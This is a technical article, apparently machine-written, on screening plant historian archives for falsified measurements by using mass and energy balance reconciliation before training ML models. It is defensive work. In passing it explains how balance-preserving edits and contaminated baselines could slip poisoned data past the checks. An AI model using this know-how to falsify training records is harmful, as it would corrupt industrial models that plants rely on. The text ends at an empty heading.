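# Screening industrial training data for falsified records with mass and energy balances

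## What reconciliation does and what is being asked of it

Data reconciliation uses conservation laws to correct a process plant's measurements. Mass and energy that enter a vessel must leave it or build up inside, so the readings from the meters around it should agree. They never agree exactly, because every instrument has some error. Reconciliation adjusts the readings as little as possible, weighted by their precision, until the mass and energy balances close exactly. A companion method, gross error detection, uses the size of the disagreement to find faulty instruments. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) reviews literature on these methods that goes back at least to 1961.

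The newer question is whether the same checks can flag deliberately falsified measurements in archived data before anyone trains a machine-learning model on it.

### The archive and how false values get into it

Plants archive time-stamped measurements in a database called a historian. Each named measurement channel, such as the flow through one pipe, is called a tag. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and their targets, describes local historians that feed a larger one for the whole site. OT Security Notes' *Historian Systems* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the usual retention period as years to decades. Few other plant records are as long or as detailed, so the historian is the natural source of training data.

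Several kinds of model learn from this data. A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure, such as a product's composition, from easier measurements. An anomaly detector learns normal operation and raises an alarm when the plant departs from it. A learned controller sets valves or targets using a model fitted to past behaviour. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, lists field measurements as training data for predictive models and historian data as the input for predicting maintenance.

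A false value can enter this record at any point between the pipe and the training set. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) covers attacks that alter measurements during acquisition and communication without triggering detection, and notes that data-driven control makes a plant more dependent on intact data. The historian is also exposed because engineers and business analysts use it, so it commonly needs a connection to the corporate network. According to MITRE ATT&CK, it often has remote services reachable from outside the control network. The copy exported for training is exposed as well. CISA encourages operators to push data out of the control network so that AI systems need no standing access to it. This protects the plant, but the model is then trained on a copy held elsewhere, perhaps by a vendor. The same guidance asks operators to manage who can modify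 the data and to protect datasets from "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning".

If someone falsifies a live signal, the controller also receives the false value and reacts to it, so the real flows change and other tags record the change. But someone who edits the archive months later disturbs nothing in the plant, and can see the whole stretch of data while doing so, including what happened next. Here, falsification means a deliberate change to recorded values in either of these ways, as opposed to an instrument fault. The unit of screening is a segment, which is a stretch of archived data over a set of tags.

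### A small flowsheet

All the worked examples use one invented flowsheet, and their arithmetic does not come from the works cited. Stream 1 splits into streams 2 and 3. Stream 2 passes through a heater and becomes stream 4, while stream 3 bypasses the heater and becomes stream 5. Streams 4 and 5 then mix into stream 6. The true flows of streams 1 to 6 are 100, 64, 36, 64, 36 and 100 kg/s. Each stream has its own meter, with a standard deviation of 1 kg/s.

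Writing x₁ to x₆ for the true flows, the four mass balances are:

- Splitter: x₁ − x₂ − x₃ = 0
- Heater: x₂ − x₄ = 0
- Bypass: x₃ − x₅ = 0
- Mixer: x₄ + x₅ − x₆ = 0

An overall balance, x₁ = x₆, also holds, but it is just the sum of these four and adds no information.

Tamhane and Mah explain how to write such equations as a matrix, here called A, with one row for each balance and one column for each stream. An entry is +1 if the stream flows into the unit, −1 if it flows out and 0 if it is not connected to the unit. The splitter's row is therefore (1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0), and the four balances together can be written as Ax = 0.

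This form assumes a steady state. If the level in a tank is rising, the balance needs an accumulation term, and if a chemical reaction takes place, it needs terms for what the reaction produces and consumes. Energy flow can be treated as another component in the same scheme, alongside mass. Thermometers on the six streams would allow an energy balance for the mixer, but it would be nonlinear because it multiplies flows by temperatures.

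### Random errors, gross errors and the balance residual

A measured value is the true value plus an error. Random error is the ordinary scatter in readings from a properly working instrument. In *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015) state the usual assumptions that the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a known covariance, independent from one sample to the next, and uncorrelated with the true values.

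A gross error is too large or too persistent to be scatter of that kind. Miscalibrated or broken instruments cause gross errors, and so do leaks, which make the balance equation wrong even though the meters may be accurate. In *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection*, Narasimhan and Jordache (1999) also list power supply fluctuations, changes in ambient conditions, and sensor wear and corrosion among the things that corrupt process measurements. Mathebula (2016), in *Application of Process Data Reconciliation in Power Plants*, describes how fouling, erosion and debris gradually degrade the nozzles, orifice plates and Venturi meters that measure feedwater flow. In a nuclear plant, that measurement accounts for at least 80% of the uncertainty in the reactor's estimated thermal power, so a fouled meter can leave operators running the reactor above or below its licensed power.

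The balance residual is the amount by which measured values fail to satisfy a balance. If y is the vector of measurements, the residuals are Ay. Suppose, for simplicity, that a faulty meter 2 reads 70 kg/s when the true flow is 64 kg/s, and the other five meters are exactly right. The splitter's residual is then 100 − 70 − 36 = −6 kg/s and the heater's is 70 − 64 = +6 kg/s. The bypass and mixer balances do not involve stream 2, so their residuals are still zero.

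### The reconciliation problem

Reconciliation looks for the set of flows x that solves

minimise (y − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − x) subject to Ax = 0.

Here y is the vector of measured values and x the vector of candidate true values, so y − x is the vector of corrections. Σ is the covariance matrix of the random errors. Its diagonal holds the variance of each meter's error, and its off-diagonal entries record how the errors of two meters vary together. The superscript ᵀ marks a transpose, which turns the column of corrections into a row so that the expression gives a single number. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to a correction to a precise meter than to an equal correction to a less precise one. In the flowsheet every variance is 1 and the errors are independent, so the quantity to minimise is the sum of the six squared corrections.

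The solution has a closed form:

x̂ = y − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ay.

Under the above assumptions about random error, x̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate of the true flows. The data enter the correction only through the balance residuals, Ay. If all the residuals are zero, the correction is zero, whatever values the record contains.

With meter 2 reading 70, the formula gives the following, in kg/s:

| Stream | Position | True flow | Measured | Reconciled |
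|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | Into the heater | 64 | 70 | 66 |
| 3 | Into the bypass | 36 | 36 | 35 |
| 4 | Out of the heater | 64 | 64 | 66 |
| 5 | Out of the bypass | 36 | 36 | 35 |
| 6 | Mixed stream | 100 | 100 | 101 |

The largest correction falls on the faulty meter, but reconciliation also spreads that meter's large error across the other five streams, whose readings were correct. All six reconciled flows are now wrong, yet they satisfy all four balances exactly, so the balances no longer show the error.

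Reconciliation reduces random error, which is what engineers want from it. If all six meters in this flowsheet are healthy, it lowers the standard deviation of each flow from 1 to about 0.58 kg/s. Narasimhan and Bhatt simulated 1,000 samples from a different network, a loop that also has six flows and four balances. By their figures, reconciliation cut the root mean square error of every flow, by about 28% to 61%, and the least precise meter improved most. *On-line optimization of a crude unit heat exchanger network* (Lid, Strand and Skogestad, 2000) describes the use of reconciliation at the Mongstad refinery in Norway to fit the mass and energy balances of 20 heat exchangers to plant measurements. The aim was to divide the cold crude oil among the exchangers so that the gas-fired heater needed as little energy as possible.

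IDAES's *Data Reconciliation of a Supercritical Coal-Fired Boiler, Flowsheet Example*, a notebook from an open-source process-modelling project, presents reconciliation as a way to refine plant data before parameter estimation. As the table shows, doing this with a suspect archive risks training a model on false values that reconciliation has made look consistent. The screen needs the residuals of the raw record, and Tamhane and Mah note that these residuals, and the test statistics built on them, can be computed without reconciling the data first.

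### Redundancy

All of this depends on having more measurements than the balances require. A measurement is redundant if one could also calculate its value from other measurements using the balances. All six meters in the flowsheet are redundant. For instance, the flow in stream 2 should equal the reading of meter 4, and also the reading of meter 1 minus that of meter 3.

Without meters 3, 4 and 5, meters 1 and 6 still check each other, but nothing checks meter 2, so a false value there leaves no residual. Narasimhan and Bhatt ran the equivalent experiment on their loop, keeping three of its six meters. Reconciliation improved the readings from two of them, which were still redundant, but left the third's error unchanged because the balances provided no other value to compare it with.

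### Faults and falsifiers

Gross error detection developed around instrument faults, which occur independently of the balances. A Venturi meter fouls because of what is in the water, whether or not the balance around the downstream splitter still closes. A fault in a redundant meter therefore nearly always breaks a balance, and it is reasonable to begin by looking for a single bad instrument. An accidental error can leave every balance closed, but only if it takes a rather special form. For example, if someone enters the wrong density for all six flow meters, every reading changes by the same percentage and all four balances still close.

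A falsifier may know the balances, which are often simple to work out from a flow diagram, and anyone able to edit one tag in an archive can probably edit several. For example, a falsifier could add 6 kg/s to tags 1, 2, 4 and 6 in the true record of the flowsheet. The values would then be 106, 70, 36, 70, 36 and 106, all the residuals would be zero, and reconciliation would leave the values unchanged. The record would look like one from a period when the plant sent more through the heater. A balance-preserving falsification is a change of this kind, which itself satisfies the balance equations and so leaves every residual unchanged.

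Some falsifiers will not take the trouble. One who changes only tag 2, from 64 to 70, produces the same record as the faulty meter. The balances flag it, but they cannot show whether the change was deliberate. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, show the same difficulty in data from a water distribution testbed, where an attack that caused a leak and a fault resembling a leak looked alike to a statistical detector. They also interviewed 19 people, including security researchers and engineers at steel and water plants. Eighteen either had not adopted a method for telling attacks from faults or had not come across one that was even nearly robust.

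Their paper is an opinion piece, and the differences it proposes between faults and attacks are hypotheses. One is that faults are abrupt and brief while attacks last. But fouling and erosion develop over long periods, so duration would be a poor rule for sorting archived data. The reasoning is stronger for another proposed difference, that attacks affect several devices at once. If a motorised valve fails, the flow meter next to it shows the effect, but if the flow meter fails, the valve is unaffected. An attacker who wants a false flow to be believed therefore has to falsify the valve's record too, so that the two are physically consistent. The more cross-checks a plant has, the more tags a falsifier must change together.

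Using reconciliation to detect attacks is a recent line of research. A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented a first version at a conference in 2021, and a doctoral thesis followed in 2025. The 2021 version handled only dynamic relations, which link the plant's state at one moment to its state at the next. In *D4R*, Reibelt, Matthes and Hagenmeyer (2026) extend the method to static relations as well, which hold at each moment, as the flowsheet's four balances do. They observe that the older use of reconciliation mainly required robust smoothing of noisy measurements, whereas attack detection needs gross errors to stand out. They demonstrate the method on small simulated systems and leave validation on real applications to future work.

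The attacks they consider also differ from falsifying a training set. Their intruder wants to cause physical damage and must hide it while the plant is running, so the defender has to respond in time. An analyst screening an archive has no such deadline and can average over hours of data and repeat every test. But someone who wants to mislead a model does not need to cause damage, and may succeed with smaller changes spread over more of the record.

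## Preparing the archive and the balance equations

Before testing a balance on archived data, an analyst has to draw its boundary, list the streams that cross it, convert their flows to mass, align the timestamps, account for material stored inside, pick out periods when the plant was nearly steady, and estimate Σ, the covariance matrix of the meters' random errors. A mistake at any of these steps can produce the same residuals as a falsified tag, or cancel those that a falsified tag produces.

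### Boundaries, streams and units

A caustic soda tank at a pulp mill in Whitecourt, Canada, illustrates the first steps. Trucks fill the tank at intervals, and six pipes carry the caustic to different parts of the mill. In *Detection and Diagnosis of Data Reconciliation Problems in an Industrial Chemical Inventory*, Han, Shah and colleagues drew the boundary around the tank. The tank had a level gauge and each pipe had a flow meter, but nothing measured what the trucks delivered. An unknown inflow can make any balance close, so they kept only the periods between deliveries, when they knew the inflow was zero.

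Listing the streams also means finding out what each tag records. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Data Quality Over Quantity* that a tag whose name suggests a raw signal may hold a calculated value. If the control system in the flowsheet calculated tag 3 as tag 1 minus tag 2, the splitter balance would close regardless of the values in tag 2, so the analyst would have to treat stream 3 as unmeasured.

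A balance can track a single component instead of total mass. Spindler (2015), in *Quality control of wastewater treatment operational data*, restricts balances to components that the process conserves and that the plant can measure in every input and output. Phosphorus in wastewater meets both conditions, but nitrogen often doesn't because some of it leaves as unmeasured gas. Where concentrations are available, balancing them together with flows is worth the effort. *Data evaluation for wastewater treatment plants* found that, at a full-scale plant, this improved the precision of key variables by 40–80%, compared with 0–70% for the simpler balances, and led to fewer wrongly identified gross errors.

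The next step is to make the units consistent. Two of the six meters at the pulp mill recorded litres per minute and four recorded kilograms per minute, so Han's group converted the units using a constant density of 1.52 kg/L. A constant density is risky when the process includes a heater. If the liquid in the flowsheet is water and the heater warms it from 20°C to 80°C, its density falls by about 2.6%. If meter 4 records volume and the analyst converts it with the cold density, the true 64 kg/s becomes 65.7 kg/s. The heater residual is then −1.7 kg/s and the mixer residual +1.7 kg/s, just as if someone had falsified tag 4. The same mistake would hide a falsification that lowered tag 4 by 1.7 kg/s.

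Clock errors have a similar effect, but only while flows are changing. If the feed rises by 6 kg/s and tag 6 runs two minutes late, the mixer balance is wrong by 6 kg/s for two minutes, or by 0.2 kg/s in an hourly average. The analyst can estimate the lag from a step change that both tags recorded.

For a tank, the residual is the change in contents minus the net inflow over the same interval. The interval should not be too short, because errors in the level readings have a larger effect over short intervals. On a water tank with an area of 50 m², a level gauge with a standard deviation of 1 mm gives the contents to within about 50 kg. The difference between two readings adds an error of about 1.2 kg/s to the balance if they are a minute apart, but only 0.02 kg/s if they are an hour apart. Spindler found that accumulation terms added too much noise to short-term wastewater balances.

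The balances also need a term for reactions. Schönenberger (2015), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection for Wastewater Treatment Processes*, used a simulated plant in which decay consumed about 60% of the suspended solids flowing in. Leaving the reaction out of the balances, or fixing it at a constant rate, caused reconciliation to shift some estimates by up to about 30%. Treating the reaction as an unmeasured flow kept the shifts below 1%. But each such flow adds an unknown, so fewer measurements may remain redundant.

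At the pulp mill, the residual still did not average zero over 40,000 one-minute readings. The process engineer confirmed there was no leak, so Han and colleagues suspected the flow meters. They assumed the level gauge was right and fitted a scale factor to each flow meter by least squares, where 1 would mean a correct reading. Five of the factors were between 1.01 and 1.05, and the sixth was about 1.7. Someone had recalibrated that meter to a range of 0–15 L/min, but the control system still converted its signal as if the range were 0–25. The recorded flow was therefore 25/15, or 1.67, times the true flow.

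So a single balance with an unmeasured inflow was enough to find a large scaling error, but it would have been much less useful for finding a small one. The confidence limits were 0.17 to 0.32 either side of the estimated factors, so a falsifier could have scaled one flow up by 10% without being detected.

### What the historian does to the residuals

A historian may not store every reading. AVEVA's *Compression testing* (2025), in the PI historian manual, describes a common method called swinging door compression. The software discards readings that lie close enough to a straight line between stored values, and recreates them later by interpolation. AVEVA's *CompDev, CompDevPercent, CompMax, and CompMin* (2024) gives 1% or 2% of a transmitter's span as a reasonable starting point for the permitted distance from the line. If the flowsheet's meters have a span of 150 kg/s, the permitted distance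 is 1.5 or 3 kg/s, which is more than their standard deviation.

In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) compressed three real flow records from BP, each nearly three hours long. Compression reduced the variance and shifted the mean by a small percentage of the standard deviation. They also point out that compressing the sum of two signals does not give the sum of the compressed signals. Flows that balance exactly at the meters therefore may not balance after the historian compresses each tag separately.

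Even a small shift matters, because averaging may not remove it. Suppose compression raises the mean of tag 2 by 0.05 kg/s, or 5% of the meter's standard deviation. This is too small to see in a single reading. But in a daily average of 10-second readings with independent errors, the heater residual has a standard deviation of only about 0.015 kg/s, so the shift would look like a small, persistent falsification. Thornhill and colleagues warn that an analyst might mistake such a shift for a leak. Widening the limits to allow for compression would also let real falsifications of the same size pass.

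*The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib et al., 2025) reports that, on mostly synthetic signals, the mean deviated by 2.1% after compression and the standard deviation was 8% too low. An analyst who estimates Σ from such data will underestimate it, and residuals from genuine records will look suspicious. Overly aggressive compression also lost 35% of brief anomalies, which could include the brief responses in neighbouring tags that would contradict a false live signal.

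An analyst can estimate how heavily a tag was compressed if this is unknown. Interpolated values lie on straight lines, so their second differences are zero except where two lines meet. Dividing the number of values by the number of non-zero second differences gives the approximate compression factor, which is the ratio of original readings to stored ones. Thornhill and colleagues would use data with a factor of up to 3, but with caution. In one industrial data set, only five of 21 tags met that limit, and the worst had a factor of about 94. Many plants have since switched compression off because storage is cheaper, but Siang and colleagues note that older parts of the same archive may still be compressed.

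Interpolation can also create a false residual when a flow changes suddenly. For a tag with stored values of 10 at noon and 20 ten seconds later, the OPC Foundation's *Terms, definitions, and abbreviated terms*, part of an industrial data-exchange standard, gives a midpoint value of 15 by sloped interpolation and 10 by stepped interpolation. Suppose the flow through the flowsheet's heater steps from 64 to 70 kg/s at 10:10. Tag 2 has stored values only at 10:00 and 10:10, while tag 4 also has one from just before the step. At 10:05, sloped interpolation gives 67 for tag 2 and 64 for tag 4, so the heater residual is +3 kg/s even though both meters were right. GE's *StepValue Tag Property* describes a setting that prevents such false ramps in its historian. In PI, the interface can send the previous reading along with a significant new one, but AVEVA says some interfaces do not support this.

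Interpolation also spreads the effect of one edited value across many rows. AVEVA recommends a maximum of eight hours between stored values, so a very steady tag may have only three a day. If tag 2 has stored values of 64 kg/s at midnight, 08:00 and 16:00, and someone changes the middle one to 70 kg/s, the interpolated record is too high for 16 hours, by an average of 3 kg/s. In a training set with one row per minute, that edit corrupts about 960 rows.

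AVEVA's *Historical data reads* (2026) lists both an arithmetic mean of the values in an interval and a time-weighted mean. The analyst's choice between them matters because a compressing historian stores more values when the flow is changing, so the arithmetic mean gives those periods too much weight. If tag 2 spends 50 minutes at 64 kg/s with two stored values, then ten minutes fluctuating around 70 kg/s with eight stored values, the arithmetic mean is 68.8 kg/s and the time-weighted mean is 65 kg/s. That difference alone could produce a heater residual of 3.8 kg/s.

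Averaging over a long period can also hide a short falsification. Adding 6 kg/s to a tag for ten minutes raises its daily mean by only 0.04 kg/s. Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad (2024), in *Flow Fusion*, describe an unintentional fault of this kind at a Norwegian oil field, where software that estimated one well's flow intermittently gave zero while the well was producing. The 24-hour averages fluctuated depending on when each day began and ended, and the cause was visible in the raw data. It makes sense to keep the raw values alongside any averages.

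A raw export can also preserve signs of editing. PI flags an edited value as substituted, according to AVEVA's *Edit an archived event value* (2024), and the audit records in AVEVA's *Edit* (2024) show the old and new values. GE's historian normally omits replaced values from a raw query unless the user asks for them. In PI, values added later with old timestamps bypass compression, so a dense patch in an otherwise compressed tag may be a late insertion. These signs can have innocent causes, since the OPC Foundation's *Modification of Historical Data/Events* gives failed sensors and failed communication as reasons for correcting a historical record. Someone who alters only the exported copy may leave none of these traces.

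### Near-steady periods

No plant is exactly steady. Bagajewicz reports in *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade* that averaging over ordinary process variation does no harm in linear systems without storage if the data are handled properly, and that the errors can be small even with storage. The analyst still has to exclude start-ups, shutdowns and large load changes, at least until a later stage of screening that can handle them.

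Siang and colleagues describe using the R-statistic to find steady periods. It is the ratio of two variances for the same tag, one calculated from the scatter around a running average and the other from the differences between successive readings. The ratio is close to 1 when the flow is steady. It rises when the flow drifts, because drift increases the first variance much more than the second. Interpolated data can make a steady flow look unsteady, because successive values along a line are nearly equal, which raises the ratio.

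Some processes never reach a steady state. In *Application of data reconciliation to a dynamically operated wastewater treatment process*, Le, Verheijen and colleagues studied a reactor that alternates between aerated and unaerated periods. They divided its record into subsets with similar operation and treated each subset as a steady state, which improved gross error detection.

A falsifier can exploit the selection of steady periods by adding a false ramp to one tag, which can make a steady period look unsteady and lead the analyst to exclude it from the screen. It is safer to check several tags on the same balance and to be suspicious if only one moves. Excluded periods remain untested, so the analyst should not count them as clean.

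### Eliminating unmeasured flows

Some streams will have no usable tag. Suppose the flowsheet lacks meters 3 and 5, leaving the bypass unmeasured. Matrix projection combines the balances so that the unmeasured flows cancel. Bagajewicz lists two alternatives, Q-R decomposition and Gauss–Jordan rearrangement.

The first step is to split the columns of A into those for measured streams, Aₘ, and those for unmeasured streams, Aᵤ:

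Aₘxₘ + Aᵤxᵤ = 0.

The analyst then finds a matrix P for which PAᵤ = 0. Multiplying the balances by P leaves

PAₘxₘ = 0,

which contains only measured flows.

Stream 3 leaves the splitter and enters the bypass, and stream 5 leaves the bypass and enters the mixer. Adding the splitter, bypass and mixer balances therefore cancels both. The heater balance contains neither stream and can stay as it is. With the balances in the order splitter, heater, bypass, mixer, the rows of P are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the result is:

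- x₁ − x₂ + x₄ − x₆ = 0
- x₂ − x₄ = 0

Together these mean that x₁ = x₆ and x₂ = x₄. The four balances reduce to two because eliminating each unmeasured flow uses up one balance. All four remaining meters are redundant, but each can be checked against only one other. Meter 2 can no longer be checked against meters 1 and 3, so its readings are easier to falsify.

If meter 4 is also missing, the only combination that cancels all three unmeasured flows is the sum of the four balances, x₁ − x₆ = 0. This equation doesn't include stream 2, so the balances can't check meter 2 in this layout. In general, a measured stream is redundant if its column in PAₘ has at least one non-zero entry, and non-redundant otherwise. An analyst can still calculate the unmeasured flows, since stream 4 equals tag 2 and streams 3 and 5 each equal tag 1 minus tag 2. But a false reading of 70 in tag 2 would make all three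 wrong by 6 kg/s.

### Estimating Σ from a record that may be false

Σ determines how large a residual must be before a statistical test treats it as a gross error. Bagajewicz calls estimating Σ an unresolved problem and knew of no significant practical implementation. The obvious approach is to measure the usual imbalance and its scatter over a past baseline period. In the flowsheet, the heater residual is tag 2 minus tag 4, so with unfalsified data it should average zero with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 kg/s.

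But the baseline may itself contain falsified values. The table shows what an analyst would learn from three different baselines, and how many standard deviations (SD) a single later reading would then be from the usual residual.

| Tag 2 during the baseline | Usual heater residual (kg/s) | Standard deviation (kg/s) | Later false reading of 70 | Later true reading of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0 | 1.41 | 4.2 SD above | As usual |
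| 6 kg/s too high half the time | 3 | 3.32 | 0.9 SD above | 0.9 SD below |
| 6 kg/s too high throughout | 6 | 1.41 | As usual | 4.2 SD below |

The false reading looks ordinary against the half-falsified baseline, and against the fully falsified one the screen accepts it and flags the true reading. Using the median instead of the mean helps if false values are a small minority of the baseline, but not if they make up half or more.

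Methods designed for faults can avoid this problem by assuming a clean baseline. At the pulp mill, Han and colleagues added equations relating each valve's position to its flow and proposed fitting them to archived data "provided these measurement do not contain any bias". Schönenberger set his alarm thresholds on a simulated 182-day calibration period, so he knew it was free of gross errors. For the models that left out the reaction or fixed its rate, the usual statistical setting could not bring false alarms down to 1%, so he adjusted the threshold directly. An analyst with a falsified baseline could make the same adjustment without realising that the imbalance was deliberate.

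One remedy is to take Σ from the instrument makers' specifications, which do not depend on the archive. In the flowsheet, they would give a mean residual of zero and a standard deviation of 1.41 kg/s, so both contaminated baselines would stand out. But a specification describes a properly installed instrument in good condition and does not cover fouling, density errors or compression, so residuals from genuine records will often exceed it as well. Sjulstad and colleagues combine data sheets with historical well tests, signal processing and professional judgement, which is more realistic but brings archived data back into the estimate.

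Calibration records show how far off an instrument was on a known date, and can explain a lasting offset. But they may not cover the whole path from the pipe to the archive. The pulp mill's meter could have passed a calibration check, because the mistake was in the control system's conversion of its signal. Someone able to edit the historian may also be able to edit the calibration files.

The best evidence is a period verified by other means, such as manual tank measurements, weighbridge tickets for deliveries, or the fiscal meters used for sales and taxes. It shows the usual imbalance and its scatter under real conditions, but only for the kinds of operation that the period includes. The reference measurements also have limits. Thomann (2008), in *Quality evaluation methods for wastewater treatment plant data*, applied five mass balances to full-scale plant data and could identify systematic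 errors of about 10–20% of the input at a 5% significance level. Thomann also checked online sensors against reference measurements in a 19-month data set. The acceptable range was within 12–17% of the reference for nitrate but as wide as 83% for ammonium. A baseline verified within such wide limits could still contain a falsification of several per cent.

These remedies work best together. The analyst can set the starting value of Σ from specifications, then use a verified period to estimate how much more scatter and imbalance is normal for the plant. If the imbalance is larger in the rest of the archive, the analyst should find a physical cause, such as a leak or a wrong density, before accepting the excess as part of the baseline.

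## Testing a segment for broken balances

With the balances written and Σ estimated, the analyst can calculate the balance residuals, r = Ay, for each snapshot, meaning one set of simultaneous readings. If some flows are unmeasured, the reduced matrix PAₘ takes the place of A. A genuine record also leaves residuals, so a test has to ask whether random error alone would plausibly produce residuals this large. That depends on their covariance matrix,

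V = AΣAᵀ.

In the flowsheet, the splitter's residual has a variance of 3 because three meters contribute to it, and the heater's has a variance of 2. Residuals that share a meter are correlated, and the off-diagonal entries of V are their covariances.

In the worked case, a falsifier changes tag 2 from 64 to 69 kg/s. With random noise set to zero, the residuals are −5 kg/s at the splitter, +5 kg/s at the heater, and zero at the bypass and the mixer.

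### All the balances at once

The global test combines the residuals into a single number:

γ = rᵀV⁻¹r.

If the only errors are random and normally distributed, γ follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of independent balances. The flowsheet has four, so γ averages 4 in genuine data and exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. In the worked case γ is 16.7, which genuine data would exceed in about 0.2% of snapshots.

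The same number comes from reconciling the data and adding up the squared corrections, each divided by its meter's variance. The test responds to any pattern of error that breaks a balance, but a high value doesn't show which tag to check. The test also loses power in large plants. Suppose a plant has 100 independent balances and 200 tags, and one false tag adds the same 16.7 to γ. The threshold is then 124, but γ averages 100 in genuine data and varies widely, so the test would detect the falsification only about 30% of the time. Testing each tag separately, as described below, would detect it about two-thirds of the time.

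### One balance at a time

The nodal test divides each residual by its own standard deviation:

zⱼ = rⱼ / √Vⱼⱼ.

In genuine data, each zⱼ follows a standard normal distribution. The worked case gives −2.89 for the splitter, 3.54 for the heater and zero for the other two. Both non-zero values are beyond ±2.49, the 5% threshold adjusted for testing four balances.

This test shows roughly where in the plant the problem is, and is useful for finding leaks and wrongly written balances. But its power depends on where the false tag is. Tag 1 appears in only one balance, the noisy one around the splitter. With ordinary noise, raising tag 1 by 5 kg/s would push the splitter's residual past the threshold only about 65% of the time, while the global test would detect the change 92% of the time.

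Errors in two streams of the same unit can also cancel. Tamhane and Mah give an example of a unit with two streams entering, two leaving, and a balance for each of three chemical components. The global statistic was 8.46, above its threshold of 7.81, and tests of the individual streams pointed to streams 2 and 3. The three nodal statistics were only 0.47, 0.24 and 1.26, because the apparent errors in those two streams nearly cancelled in every balance.

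### One tag at a time

The measurement test uses the corrections that reconciliation makes. It divides each correction by the standard deviation that the correction would have in genuine data:

zᵢ = (yᵢ − x̂ᵢ) / sd(yᵢ − x̂ᵢ).

Each zᵢ is again standard normal if nothing is wrong. In the flowsheet, every meter has a variance of 1 and every reconciled flow a variance of 1/3, so each correction has a variance of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.816 kg/s. When errors in different meters are correlated, Tamhane and Mah recommend multiplying the corrections by Σ⁻¹ before standardising them, because that version has optimal properties for detecting a single gross error. The two versions are identical when the errors are independent.

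The worked case gives these values:

| Stream | Recorded (kg/s) | Reconciled (kg/s) | Correction (kg/s) | Measurement statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.83 | −0.83 | −1.02 |
| 2 | 69 | 65.67 | 3.33 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 36 | 35.17 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 64 | 65.67 | −1.67 | −2.04 |
| 5 | 36 | 35.17 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 100 | 100.83 | −0.83 | −1.02 |

Tag 2 is well beyond the threshold of 2.63, which is adjusted for testing six tags. Commercial reconciliation software commonly includes this test and produces a convenient ranked list of suspect tags. The top-ranked tag is not always the false one, so identifying the false record takes further steps.

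### How reconciliation spreads the error

As in the earlier example with tag 2 at 70 kg/s, reconciliation has also changed the five genuine records, and tag 4 is now 1.67 kg/s too high. The squared error summed over the six streams has fallen from 25 to 8.3, so reconciliation has improved the data by that measure, even though it has made five of the six values worse.

Özyurt and Pike (2004), in *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection*, call this effect smearing. It happens because reconciliation minimises squared corrections, so the larger the error in a single reading, the more it shifts the estimates, with no upper limit.

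To fix this, they replace the square with a function that grows more slowly for large errors. They compared six such functions, first tuning each to be about 95.5% as efficient as least squares on clean data. In one, devised by the statistician Frank Hampel, a reading's influence increases as it does in least squares up to an error of 1.35 standard deviations, stays constant up to 2.7, and then falls to zero at 5.4. Hampel's function gives reconciled flows of 100.07, 64.13, 35.93, 64.13, 35.93 and 100.07 kg/s in the worked case. The largest remaining error is 0.13 kg/s instead of 1.67, and the correction to tag 2 is 4.87 kg/s, close to the true 5.

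Özyurt and Pike tried their methods on five problems from the literature and on data from two industrial processes, refinery alkylation and sulfuric acid production. Hampel's function and one based on the Cauchy distribution gave promising results, and the robust methods performed about as well as an iterative form of the measurement test, without iterating. With these two functions, however, the minimisation can have several local solutions, even when the balances are linear, so software may settle on the wrong one. Two of the other functions avoid this problem, but large errors still have some effect on their estimates.

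A robust fit is better than least squares if the analyst needs reconciled values from a suspect segment. It can still fail if several false tags are consistent with each other, because it may then treat the genuine tags as outliers.

### Correcting the threshold when there are many tests

A single standard normal statistic falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of genuine snapshots. With six independent statistics, at least one would fall outside that range in 26% of genuine snapshots. In a plant with 200 tags, about ten would fall outside it in each genuine snapshot, on average.

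The usual correction, named after the statistician Zbyněk Šidák, makes each test stricter so that the whole group has a false alarm rate of at most α. For m two-sided tests, the threshold is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability

α* = ½[1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)].

With α = 0.05, the critical value is 2.49 for the four balances, 2.63 for the six tags and about 3.66 for 200 tags. The guarantee holds even though the statistics are correlated. In the worked case, the genuine tag 4 has a statistic of 2.04, which would have exceeded the critical value of 1.96 that applies without the correction.

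Tamhane and Mah point out that m should be the number of distinct statistics. If two tags appear in the balances in the same way, their measurement statistics always have the same magnitude, and counting both would make the test stricter than necessary.

Testing many snapshots raises the same problem. A year of hourly snapshots gives 8,760 global tests, and at the 5% level about 438 would raise an alarm in a genuine record. If the hourly errors are independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% would require raising the threshold from 9.49 to about 29.6. The worked case, at 16.7, would then pass. For an archive screen, it is more sensible to accept some isolated alarms and look for periods with many more than expected. The later section on slow falsification covers averaging and other ways to combine evidence over time.

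All these thresholds also assume that Σ is right. If the flowsheet's meters have a standard deviation of 1.5 kg/s instead of the assumed 1 kg/s, the global test will flag 38% of genuine snapshots instead of 5%. Tamhane and Mah listed adjusting the tests for an estimated Σ as an open research problem. The analyst can check the threshold by running the test on the verified period used to estimate the usual imbalance, preferably on a part held back from that estimate. If the test flags far more than 5% of those snapshots, the threshold needs to change before the analyst applies it to the rest of the archive.

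### Comparing a false tag with a leak

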